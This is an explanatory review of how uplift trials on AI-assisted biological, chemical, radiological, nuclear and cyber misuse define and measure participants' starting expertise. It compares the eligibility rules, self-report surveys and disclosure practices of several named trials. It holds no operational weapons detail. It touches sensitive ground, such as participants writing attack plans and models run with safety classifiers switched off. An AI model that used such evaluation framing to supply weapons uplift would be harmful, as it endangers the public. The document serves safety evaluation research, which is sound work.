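# Measuring the baseline expertise of participants in AI misuse uplift trials

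## What an uplift trial estimates and why starting skill matters

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how far access to an AI model changes what people can do. In research on AI misuse, the tasks, such as growing cells in a laboratory or breaking into a practice computer network, stand in for steps toward serious harm, and the participants stand in for the people who might attempt it. Most published trials concern biology. Others cover cyberattacks or the wider group of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Companies and governments use the results to help decide how tightly to guard a model.

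Researchers run these trials because a model's own test scores don't account for the person using it. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. That result doesn't establish whether an untrained person could use such a model to do the same work at a laboratory bench. The answer depends partly on the person's starting skill, which determines what they could have done without the model and affects how well they can use its replies.

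### The Active Site trial

The best-known laboratory example is a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three tasks made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two tasks were a warm-up with pipettes and a measurement of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to find a method and pick the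 right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two arms. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The 76 people in the control arm could use only the internet, and firewalls blocked AI tools. Staff who did not know which arm a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success.

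Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio, the completion rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm, of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. At the rates they observed, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

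The individual tasks provide more evidence. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm, and the AI arm did better at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that the AI arm's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the control arm's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, and a very large one looks improbable for these participants with these models.

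The participants used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and report that the models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. No such trials had been run when they wrote, and a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also relies on the Active Site result for novices' performance in laboratory tasks.

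### An average over particular people

Uplift, in the sense that matters for misuse, is the change in human performance that AI access causes, compared with how the same people would perform using the other resources open to them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing senses. The policy research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute uses the term with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind, and OpenAI has applied it to changes between versions of a model. The paper also notes that "uplift" suggests improvement, although the effect can be zero or negative. In the Active Site trial, the estimate for the core sequence is slightly negative, at minus 1.4 percentage points.

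Nobody can observe uplift in one person. Each participant has two possible results, one with the AI model and one without it, and the trial reveals only one of them. What researchers can estimate is an average:

*uplift = average result if everyone had AI access − average result if nobody had it*

Random assignment lets a trial estimate how much the model helps. Because assignment doesn't depend on how clever, diligent or good with their hands participants are, the two arms contain the same mix of people, apart from chance differences. The control arm's results therefore approximate how the AI arm would have done without the model. This holds whatever the participants are like and however the researchers found them.

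However, the average uplift depends on the mix of participants. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI access raises the success rate by 2 percentage points among people who have never studied biology and by 12 points among biology students. If four-fifths of a trial's participants have never studied biology, the expected uplift is 4 points (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12). If the proportions are reversed, it is 10 points with the same model and tasks. Both trials would be fair comparisons, and the participants in both could be called novices.

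Methodologists distinguish internal validity, whether AI access really caused the difference, from external validity, whether the finding carries over to other people, tasks and settings. Randomization addresses much of internal validity but doesn't establish external validity. The Active Site trial recruited people from greater Boston through advertisements at universities, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Participants could spare four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Undergraduates made up 81% of them. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and 18% from the humanities and elsewhere. Active Site's summary gives an uplift range for "the average novice", but the trial's novices were mostly Boston-area science students who were new to lab work and often had some background in the subject. The estimate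 may also hold for a self-taught adult with no science courses, but the randomization doesn't show that it does.

There are good reasons to expect uplift to vary with starting skill, but they conflict on whether novices benefit most. Novices have more to gain because experts already know much of what the model can explain. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next, which could explain why models that beat experts on written tests helped the study's participants so little.

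In the DNA assembly task reanalysed by Rodriguez and colleagues, participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of seventeen, which required reading sequences but no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right fragments but the wrong assembly method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did. The models had frequently given bad advice. A trained molecular biologist might well have caught some of those errors and gained more from the same conversations, but this is conjecture because the trial included none.

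The kind of task matters too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Together with the Active Site result, these findings suggest that "novice uplift" should not be treated as a single quantity, because a person can lack bench skill, subject knowledge or both, and computer tasks don't require bench skill.

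### Where the skill tiers come from

Trials sort people into skill tiers, such as novice, student and expert, largely because developers' safety frameworks describe actors this way. These frameworks are published policies that describe which capabilities would require a company to add safeguards. Their descriptions of the actors are brief. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) refers to "novice" actors, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of 2025, refers to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate degrees in science and engineering subjects. Amazon's 2025 framework refers to a "non-subject matter expert". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) describes actors as low to medium resourced and doesn't specify their training.

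These phrases overlap but don't mean the same thing. A humanities student who has taken no science courses is not a subject-matter expert, but also lacks a basic technical background. A well-funded group can hire skilled people, but a group with little money may include a biologist, so funding is an imperfect measure of skill. The companies also revise their frameworks, so a trial report needs to state which version its tiers come from.

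Researchers have to turn a phrase like "non-expert" into a rule for recruiting people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines the non-expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science, and sets a minimum and maximum level of prior expertise for most kinds of weapon. This definition excludes people with no relevant training as well as experts. Hong and colleagues set an upper limit on prior laboratory time and accepted students of any subject. Cyber trials need a recruitment rule too. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* concerns a trial with 157 participants, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to learn about "lower-skilled threat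 actors", a term that also has to be defined.

### Three jobs for one measure

Baseline expertise is the relevant knowledge and skill a participant has before AI access begins. Researchers use measures of it to decide who may enter a trial, to balance the arms, and to compare uplift between skill tiers. A measure that works for one of these purposes may not work for another.

A measure used to decide who may enter a trial must place people on the correct side of a cutoff. It need not distinguish three years of laboratory work from ten, since both exceed any novice limit. But it must be accurate in absolute terms, because reports and policy debates describe the result as one about novices. If several experienced laboratory workers conceal their experience and get in, random assignment will spread them across both arms, and the comparison stays fair. However, the result then describes a more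 skilled group than "novice" implies. Checking that the arms are similar will not reveal the problem, because both contain experienced workers.

Balancing the arms demands less of a baseline measure. Random assignment makes the arms equal on average, but a single draw can put more of the able people in one arm. When only nine of 153 participants complete the core sequence, the placement of two or three of them could change the result. Researchers can guard against this with any measure that predicts performance, even if it doesn't strictly measure expertise. In the control arm of the Active Site trial, for example, nonverbal reasoning predicted success in cell culture. The measure also doesn't need to establish which scores count as "novice" or "student", and a noisy measure still helps, though less.

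Researchers have to measure expertise before random assignment if they use the measure to guide that assignment. They should also measure it beforehand if they only use it to adjust the results later, because several days with or without an AI model may change how people answer. But participants in the Active Site trial filled in their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after the arms had begun work under different conditions.

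Comparing uplift between tiers is the most demanding use of an expertise measure, because the measure must sort people correctly over the whole range of skill. Each tier also needs enough people in both arms to yield its own estimate. Misclassifying students as novices and novices as students brings the two tiers' estimates closer together and can hide a real difference. The Active Site participants were poorly suited to this comparison because 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Hong and colleagues did not find that prior experience changed the effect in cell culture, but this is therefore weak evidence that it makes no difference.

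Researchers can randomly assign AI access but not expertise, a problem that no test of expertise can solve. Doctoral students in biology may also differ from novices in age, work habits and practice in reading technical papers, and any of these could explain why one group gains more than the other. A trial can therefore show that uplift differs between the groups without showing that biological knowledge caused the difference. The difference alone may be enough for a company that wants to know which people its model would help, but it is not enough to predict what would happen if novices first took a course in molecular biology.

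## Degrees, courses and laboratory time as eligibility rules

Most uplift trials sort people into skill tiers by their credentials: a completed degree, a university course, or time spent working in a laboratory. Applicants already have these credentials, recruiters can check them easily, and readers recognize them. But recruiters are using a biology course as a proxy for what an applicant understands and weeks in a laboratory as a proxy for what they can do.

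Researchers have mostly chosen a credential that suits the trial's tasks. Where participants only had to write, researchers asked about education. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks about the stages of making a biological weapon. Half were biology experts with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience (hands-on work with living cells and chemicals). The other half were students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. Gupta and colleagues also sorted applicants by coursework, for a trial in which each participant wrote a plan for an attack with one kind of CBRN weapon.

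Trials with real laboratory work have instead limited participants' prior laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in mammalian cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA and copying it in bacteria) or qPCR (which measures how much of a particular DNA or RNA sequence a sample contains). Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Their ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, had no wet-lab experience. The researchers reasoned that in biology an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

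| Trial and tier | Tasks | Least expertise allowed | Most expertise allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 50 experts | Written answers | A PhD and professional wet-lab experience | No limit |
| OpenAI, 50 students | Written answers | One university-level biology course | No limit beyond the label "student-level" |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Laboratory work | No minimum in biology | Two weeks of hands-on cell culture, cloning or qPCR |
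| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 10 novices | Laboratory work | No minimum stated | No wet-lab experience |
| Gupta and colleagues, 139 non-experts in the biological part | Written attack plans | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished undergraduate major or minor in biology, or equivalent experience |

Neither of the two laboratory trials limited participants' prior study. Of the 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 15 held a bachelor's degree and seven a master's. Some of these 22 may have been biology graduates with little laboratory experience. Another 94 had spent at least a year in college without completing a degree, a category that includes both second-year students and those about to graduate. The recorded field of study also depends on how researchers code it. Science and engineering students make up 82%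 of the participants in the main text and 88% in an appendix table.

Romero-Severson and colleagues word the Los Alamos rule in two ways, describing their participants as having no "wet-lab experience" in one place and no "biology-lab experience" in another. A chemist who had never worked in a biology laboratory would fit only the second description. The paper's section on study subjects gives the number of participants and their employer, but no degrees, courses or test scores. A national laboratory employs many scientists, and under this rule a physicist with a doctorate but no such experience would count as a novice, just as a payroll clerk would.

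OpenAI's student participants had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than it had expected, which it attributed to how it had recruited them. It therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or about how its students compared with its experts. A requirement of at least one course could not have prevented this, because it sets no upper limit on education or experience. OpenAI also required every participant to be a US citizen or permanent resident and to pass a criminal background check. These two requirements don't measure skill, but they narrow the group that the result describes.

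### Amazon's floors and ceilings

The trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights has the most detailed published eligibility scheme. Gupta and colleagues call the minimum level of relevant education the floor and the maximum the ceiling. They set a separate floor and ceiling for each kind of weapon because the underlying sciences differ. The scheme counts Advanced Placement (AP) classes, which American students take in high school, as college-level courses.

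| Weapon type | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, such as toxicology or chemical engineering | An undergraduate major or minor in chemistry or a related field, in progress but not completed, or equivalent professional or recreational experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course focusing on microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, such as genetics or epidemiology | An undergraduate major or minor in biology or a related life science, in progress but not completed, or equivalent professional or recreational experience |
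| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation, such as radiochemistry or health physics | An undergraduate major or minor in physics or a related field, in progress but not completed, that included coursework in radiology, health physics, nuclear physics or nuclear engineering |
| Nuclear | None | No more than two courses covering nuclear science |

Courses in anatomy, nutrition and ecology don't count toward the minimum biology requirement, although any of them might satisfy OpenAI's requirement of a university-level biology course.

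Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding people below the floor. They argue that someone with no technical education cannot turn a model's instructions into action, and that such a person would face so many other obstacles, from reading chemical names to carrying out a synthesis, that they could not produce a working weapon even with the help of a highly capable model. The argument is plausible and fits safety frameworks that refer to people with a basic technical background. But it concerns carrying out an attack, and the participants only wrote plans, so the trial could not have tested it even if it had included people below the floor.

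In the Los Alamos trial, several participants who had never worked in a wet lab completed a procedure for making bacteria produce a protein. This is only weak evidence against the argument for a floor, because the procedure is far simpler than making a weapon, specialists helped participants who got stuck, and some participants may have been well educated in other sciences. But it suggests that researchers should test the argument by recruiting some people below the floor.

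Gupta and colleagues justify the ceiling by arguing that people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out an attack without a model, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. They add that safety frameworks focus mostly on people whom a model would newly enable, so experts' performance doesn't inform the decision to release a model.

Excluding everyone who has finished a biology degree sets the cutoff too low for this argument, because most new biology graduates probably could not carry out a biological attack unaided. The cutoff also fits some companies' policies poorly. A biology graduate has the basic technical background that Anthropic's 2025 policy describes but could not have entered the biological part of Amazon's trial, although a physics graduate who had taken one course in cell biology could have.

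The chemical and biological limits also treat informal learning inconsistently, because the ceilings count professional and recreational experience while the floors count only courses. A hobbyist who has never taken a course falls below the floor, however much they know, but a chemistry student with the same hobby might exceed the ceiling, depending on what the recruiters accept as "equivalent" experience.

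The nuclear limits differ because participants in this part planned how to acquire material for a nuclear weapon and smuggle it across a border. Gupta and colleagues set no floor because introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapons design and no standard degree covers theft and smuggling. Their ceiling still counts courses in nuclear science, which measure little of the skill the task requires. A retired police officer who spent years investigating smuggling gangs would be a non-expert under the published rule. The researchers did ask about military and organizational affiliation in the registration survey, so they may have noticed such people.

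To fill these tiers, Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people through professors and other specialists, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. More than 2,000 registered and completed a survey on topics including their degree status, coursework and experience with AI models. Staff then checked every registrant by hand against the eligibility rules and assigned those who qualified to a weapon type. This yielded 527 usable "red teams", each apparently one participant. That is about a quarter of registrants and one in thirteen of those invited. The published group sizes add up to 531, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

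They also don't report how many registrants were ineligible, how many withdrew and how many wrote unusable plans. Turning away ineligible people brings the sample closer to the definition of a non-expert. But if less confident people tended to withdraw, the remaining participants may be more able than the typical person who meets that definition.

Gupta and colleagues also don't break the 527 down by coursework or degree status, although their survey collected both. Participants in the biological part may have ranged from someone who had completed a single course to someone weeks from finishing a biology degree. Readers can't tell which kind was more common, and the two might benefit very differently from an AI model.

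Amazon's experts graded the plans and didn't write any, and they had to meet separate criteria. Technical graders needed at least one of three qualifications:

- a doctorate in the relevant science, or an advanced stage of one
- specific expertise in CBRN weapons
- for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor

Operational graders assessed practical matters such as how likely security forces were to stop the plot. They qualified through doctoral research on the tactics of terrorists or criminals, substantial peer-reviewed work on the topic, or long experience, typically ten years or more, in relevant military, intelligence or police roles. The retired investigator who counts as a non-expert participant in the nuclear part could also qualify as an expert grader. In all, 67 people filled 46 technical and 32 operational places, and the radiological and nuclear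 panels largely overlapped.

Expert status also depends on the trial. A doctoral student near the end of a degree could grade plans as an expert in Amazon's trial but would not meet OpenAI's requirement of a PhD. Many people with a bachelor's degree in the relevant science, including master's students and laboratory technicians, are too qualified to participate in Amazon's trial but not qualified enough to grade its plans. The trial's findings therefore don't apply directly to them. Plans written with help from a pre-release model met the researchers' criteria for material uplift only in the radiological part of the trial.

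### What each credential measures

A completed course shows that an applicant studied a subject and passed, but not how much they remember. Under the rules of both OpenAI and Gupta and colleagues, a course from ten years ago counts as much as one that ended last week. Neither rule considers whether the course included practical classes. Someone who has attended lectures on cell biology may be able to spot an unsuitable type of cell in a written plan without knowing how to keep bacteria out of a culture. Coursework is therefore a better guide to performance on written tasks than to performance at the bench.

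A degree measures breadth, since its holder has covered a whole curriculum. Two biology graduates may still share little beyond the basics if one specialized in forest ecology and the other in virology. A doctorate shows greater depth in a narrower area, but the degree alone doesn't show which area. A biologist can earn one by analyzing data on a computer, without handling living cells. OpenAI guarded against this by requiring professional wet-lab experience as well as a PhD. Gupta and colleagues preferred graders whose specialty related to the weapon agent in the plan.

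A rule based on degrees also changes a person's eligibility abruptly. A biology student learns steadily for several years while staying under Amazon's ceiling, then exceeds it on graduating. A rule based on the number of relevant courses would follow the learning more closely, although recruiters would have to decide which courses are relevant.

Bench time measures practice in the techniques a person has performed. Researchers who limit it mainly want to limit tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that people typically acquire such knowledge only through years of practice. If so, someone with two weeks of experience has little more of it than someone with none, and the exact cutoff matters less than whether the rule reliably excludes people with months or years of practice.

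Practice in one technique may not help much with another. Hong and colleagues allow for this by naming three techniques in their rule, but they don't include pipetting, the transfer of small, exact volumes of liquid with a handheld device. Laboratory workers pipette in almost every procedure, and a student can learn to do it in a chemistry class. On the trial's survey of biology experience, participants averaged about 2.5 points out of 6 for pipetting, about 1 for qPCR, and roughly half a point each for cell culture and cloning. Their pipetting scores varied widely, with the middle half of each arm spanning four of the six points.

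The eligible participants seem to have started with very different amounts of practice in a basic skill. However, some may have counted practice from the trial's own pipetting task, which they began before filling in the survey.

A limit on laboratory time also has to specify how that time is counted. Hong and colleagues' wording could mean two weeks in total or two weeks in each technique, which would allow up to six. A week might be forty hours at the bench or a single afternoon class. Someone who watched a supervisor for two weeks has also had less practice than someone who repeated the procedure every day. Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking applicants how many times they have completed a procedure and whether anyone helped.

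### One student under four sets of rules

A second-year biology major might have passed courses in cell biology, ecology and general chemistry, and spent three weeks over the summer growing human cells in culture on a full-time laboratory placement.

A student who has taken more than one university-level biology course, completed a summer laboratory placement and has no PhD would fall into OpenAI's student tier. The placement makes no difference, because laboratory experience matters only for the expert tier.

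Hong and colleagues would exclude the student as too experienced, because three weeks of mammalian cell culture exceeds their two-week limit. That decision depends on the details of the placement. Work with insect cells would not have counted towards the limit. If the student had worked with mammalian cells for only two afternoons a week, the placement would have amounted to six half-days, and a recruiter might reasonably have let the student in.

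The student could not join the trial run by Romero-Severson and colleagues either, because it excluded anyone with wet-lab experience. The student might be ineligible even without the summer placement, since most biology majors attend practical classes in their first year and a strict reading of the rule would count these. The trial also recruited only Los Alamos employees.

Gupta and colleagues would accept the student as a non-expert in the biological part of their trial, because the cell biology course meets the floor and the unfinished major is within the ceiling. The student could qualify for the chemical part through the chemistry course, and for the nuclear part, which has no floor. The student would not qualify for the radiological part, because they haven't studied radiation. If ecology had been the student's only biology course, they would fall below the biological floor, despite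 majoring in biology and spending three weeks growing human cells.

The two laboratory trials' definition of a novice is stricter in some cases and looser in others. Suppose a second person has completed a biology degree online, without practical classes, and has never worked in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues would accept this graduate as a novice, and so would Romero-Severson and colleagues if the graduate worked at Los Alamos. Gupta and colleagues would exclude the graduate from the biological part as too expert. OpenAI's course requirement would admit the graduate to the student tier, unless its recruiters took "student-level" to exclude people who had finished a degree.

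| Trial | Second-year student with three weeks of cell culture | Biology graduate with no laboratory experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Student | Probably student |
| Hong and colleagues | Too experienced | Novice |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Too experienced | Novice, if a Los Alamos employee |
| Gupta and colleagues, biological part | Non-expert | Too expert |

The trials' rules therefore rank these two people's expertise in opposite orders, and no single scale from novice to expert is consistent with those rules. A reviewer who averaged the "novice" results of the Amazon and Active Site trials would combine groups that each exclude some of the people in the other. Short summaries hide this problem. For example, Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier studies lists the Active Site participants only as "153 novices" and those in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues as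 "57 novices".

### What reports disclose about participants

Readers can only notice such differences if reports describe the participants. AI companies publish many of their evaluations in system cards, also called model reports, which accompany a model's release and can be much less detailed than a research paper. Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier studies includes Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had eight to ten people per condition. They list its uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, but give no skill tier, degree or laboratory experience for the participants. In groups this small, one or two trained biologists could change such a ratio considerably. The table also includes a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, again without their backgrounds, and a 2024 trial with 30 "experts".

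*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard that addresses this kind of gap by listing what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations. It mentions Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as a test that can provide valuable information, though its value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine its methods. The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for an AI model, and the paper offers only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. But benchmark reports often include people too, as a comparison group or as graders, and the checklist's items about them apply equally well to uplift trials.

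McCaslin and colleagues say a report should describe the people in any human comparison group and how the evaluators recruited them. It should at least give the time allowed and the resources available, such as internet access. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators motivated people to do well and how long a typical question took. These details help readers interpret a weak result, because experts who are hurried or badly paid may perform like people with less training.

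The requirements for graders are similar. A report must at least state their specific qualifications, such as a PhD in microbiology, and any institutional affiliation. For full credit, it must also state how many graders there were and how the evaluators recruited them, because McCaslin and colleagues warn that recruitment can introduce selection bias. Reports may leave out details that could identify a grader. If publishing information could help someone misuse a model, the developer can instead show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

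These requirements would often reveal only which credential a company relied on. A company could satisfy the item on qualifications by naming a degree, without reporting whether the graders had ever performed the procedures they assessed. One of the standard's invented examples counts a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points" toward a higher risk rating, without defining a novice. The example illustrates a different item, on committing to an interpretation in advance, but a company that adopted such a threshold could cross it or stay below it by changing its eligibility rule, without changing the model.

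Model reports appear to fall well short of the standard. According to Gupta and colleagues, the work on STREAM found that no report satisfied its criteria. That finding covers the whole checklist, so it doesn't show how often companies fail to describe participants. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that some reports claim a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were, and that others include no human comparison where one would be highly relevant.

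The standard doesn't cover trials published separately, as the four compared here were, but its questions about people are still a useful test of what each trial discloses. Hong and colleagues disclose the most. They report where they advertised, how they paid participants and, for each arm, participants' education, field of study and experience by technique. OpenAI gives its criteria for each tier and its vetting rules, and frankly describes how its students differed from the ones it wanted. Gupta and colleagues publish exact rules and recruitment numbers but don't describe the people they accepted. Romero-Severson and colleagues report little beyond their participants' employer and lack of laboratory experience.

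Even the fullest of these descriptions doesn't let a reader apply another trial's rule. Hong and colleagues report degree level and field of study separately, so their tables don't show how many Active Site participants had completed a degree in biology. Without that number, a reader can't work out how many would exceed Amazon's biological ceiling.

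## Self-reported experience and its errors

Researchers usually learn about participants' experience by asking them. Even a limit on prior laboratory time depends on what applicants report, unless recruiters check it against records. An answer can be wrong because the applicant misremembers or misjudges their experience, or lies to get a paid place in the trial.

### How answers become scores and tiers

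Self-report takes four main forms. A yes-or-no question sorts people into those with experience and those without it, so one afternoon in a laboratory counts as much as ten years. A question about years of experience lets researchers choose a cutoff, but two people who each spent a year in a laboratory may have done very different work there. On a checklist, people mark which of the listed techniques they have performed, and researchers add up the answers, sometimes giving extra points for frequency. In a self-rating, people judge their own skill, and researchers usually average the ratings across several questions.

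These forms can put the same person at different levels of experience. The table gives plausible answers from someone who ran qPCR every day for one summer four years ago.

| Form | Example question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Have you ever worked in a biology laboratory? | Yes | Experienced |
| Years | How many years of laboratory experience do you have? | A quarter of a year | Novice, if the limit is one year |
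| Checklist | Which of these five techniques have you performed? | Pipetting and qPCR | 2 out of 5 |
| Self-rating | How skilled are you at laboratory work, from 1 to 7? | 2 or 4, depending on whom they compare themselves with | Novice or intermediate |

Participants filling in a checklist of techniques have to remember which ones they have used, which is probably easier than judging how good they are at them. But adding up the answers gives every technique equal weight, so the total depends heavily on which techniques the researchers list.

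### Active Site's biology survey

The survey in the Active Site trial covers five areas: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, qPCR, and transfection (putting DNA into cells), which it groups with work on the harmless virus that participants later tried to produce. Each area gets a score from 0 to 6, for a total of 0 to 30. Hong and colleagues don't print the questions, so readers can't tell whether 6 points for cell culture means six attempts, six months of practice, or a high self-rating of skill.

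The control arm averaged 4.4 points and the AI arm 5.0, with medians of 3 and 4. Pipetting accounted for about half of the average total in both arms, and the median participant scored zero for cell culture, cloning and transfection. Differences between participants' totals therefore partly reflect differences in pipetting experience.

Hong and colleagues describe the participants' experience as "novice-level" because 84% of them scored 10 or less. They don't explain why they chose 10 as the boundary. Someone with the maximum score for cell culture and 4 points for pipetting would count as novice-level, although few people would call that person a novice at growing cells. About 20 participants scored above 10, which requires points in at least two areas, even though all of them had met the two-week eligibility limit. Their scores may be compatible with the limit, since it doesn't cover pipetting,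 but nobody can check this without the questions.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents its trial as a baseline for comparison with future results. Researchers who repeat the trial with newer models will want to recruit people with similar experience, so they will need the questions about experience as well as the scores.

### What "baseline" meant in the Active Site trial

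Participants filled in some baseline surveys at the fifth session, after random assignment. The paper doesn't specify which ones, but the missing answers are a clue. Five participants have no recorded sex or education level, three in the control arm and two in the AI arm. The published statistics imply that five people also lack a score on the biology survey. Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours of the start, which matches the number with missing data in that arm. If participants had answered these questions before assignment, the records would probably include answers from the people who withdrew.

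The fifth-session surveys probably covered participants' backgrounds, biology experience, self-confidence, perfectionism and attitudes to AI models. They didn't include the eligibility check, which came before the trial, or the nonverbal reasoning test, which came at the end.

By the fifth session, participants had spent up to 16 hours in the laboratory over four sessions. Half of the AI arm passed the pipetting task within about two days of starting, and half of the control arm within about three. Many participants therefore reported their earlier pipetting experience just after several days of intensive practice.

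There is no sign that this distorted the comparison much. The AI arm's average pipetting score was only 0.3 points higher than the control arm's, a difference that chance easily explains. But the practice could have raised scores in both arms, making participants look more experienced than they were on arrival. It could also have hidden a small initial difference between the arms.

Self-ratings of skill are more easily distorted than counts of past work when researchers collect them after some participants have used an AI model, because the ratings may partly reflect the model's help. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI access reported more confidence in their answers than people without it at every point during the tasks.

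### Fifty-seven self-described novices

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, relied on self-reported backgrounds to classify all 57 participants in their trial as novices. They define novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They then divided the participants into two groups that did different work.

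| | Non-STEM group | STEM group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 47 |
| Stated background | Mostly humanities and social sciences | Science or engineering, with experience in the programming language Python |
| Tasks | Six sets of written and multiple-choice questions | Three coding tasks and a long virology design task |
| Workload | Many questions over two months | Typically one task |
| Comparison | Each person alternated between AI access and the internet alone | Each person worked under one condition only |
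| Pay | $28 an hour | $50 an hour |

Across all the tasks, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after statistical adjustment. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 that they label as an interval for an odds ratio. An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by incorrect ones) rather than the percentage correct. The figures are consistent with an odds ratio, because going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.4. The effect is still large, but the 4.16 can't be compared directly with the ratios of success rates that Hong and colleagues report.

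The result also can't show whether people with scientific training gained more than people without it, because the two groups had no tasks in common. The non-STEM group averaged 5.1% on a virology troubleshooting test without AI access and 27.7% with it. The STEM group's scores on a coding task about DNA fragments rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. That larger gain could come from the participants' training, the task, or the different design and pay.

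Results within the STEM group suggest that the task matters a great deal. On the virology design task, participants with AI access averaged 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% of those without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the paper that documents the method, which left less for a model to contribute. To separate the effects of background and task, they would have needed to give both groups at least some of the same tasks, with and without AI access.

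The number 57 is also misleading for the written questions, which only ten people answered. They were expected to give 394 answers, or about 39 each. Readers need to know exactly who was in such a small group, and Zhang and colleagues list all ten backgrounds. The list includes graduates in English and film, but also two people who had studied computing and a psychology student specializing in neuroscience, so "non-STEM" is a loose description. The paper has no similar list for the 47 people in the STEM group, so it doesn't show how many had studied biology.

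The paper reproduces 16 randomly selected notes from participants. One participant wrote of having "no real context or background knowledge", but two other notes suggest that some participants knew more than the word "novice" implies. A control participant, working on a question set assigned to the non-STEM group, reported relying partly on "my past wet lab work". A participant in the virology design task described "recalling how GoldenGate cloning works". GoldenGate cloning is a method of joining pieces of DNA, and the participant may have learned about it during the two-hour reading period at the start of the task. Neither note proves that the researchers misclassified anyone, since their definition of a novice allows a little experience.

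The non-STEM group's expertise probably changed during the trial as well. People who spend two months researching difficult biology questions are likely to learn some biology, so their answers about their backgrounds describe them less accurately by the end. Alternating between the two conditions should spread this learning fairly evenly across both, which keeps the comparison reasonable, but the average result then describes people who had already learned some biology during the trial.

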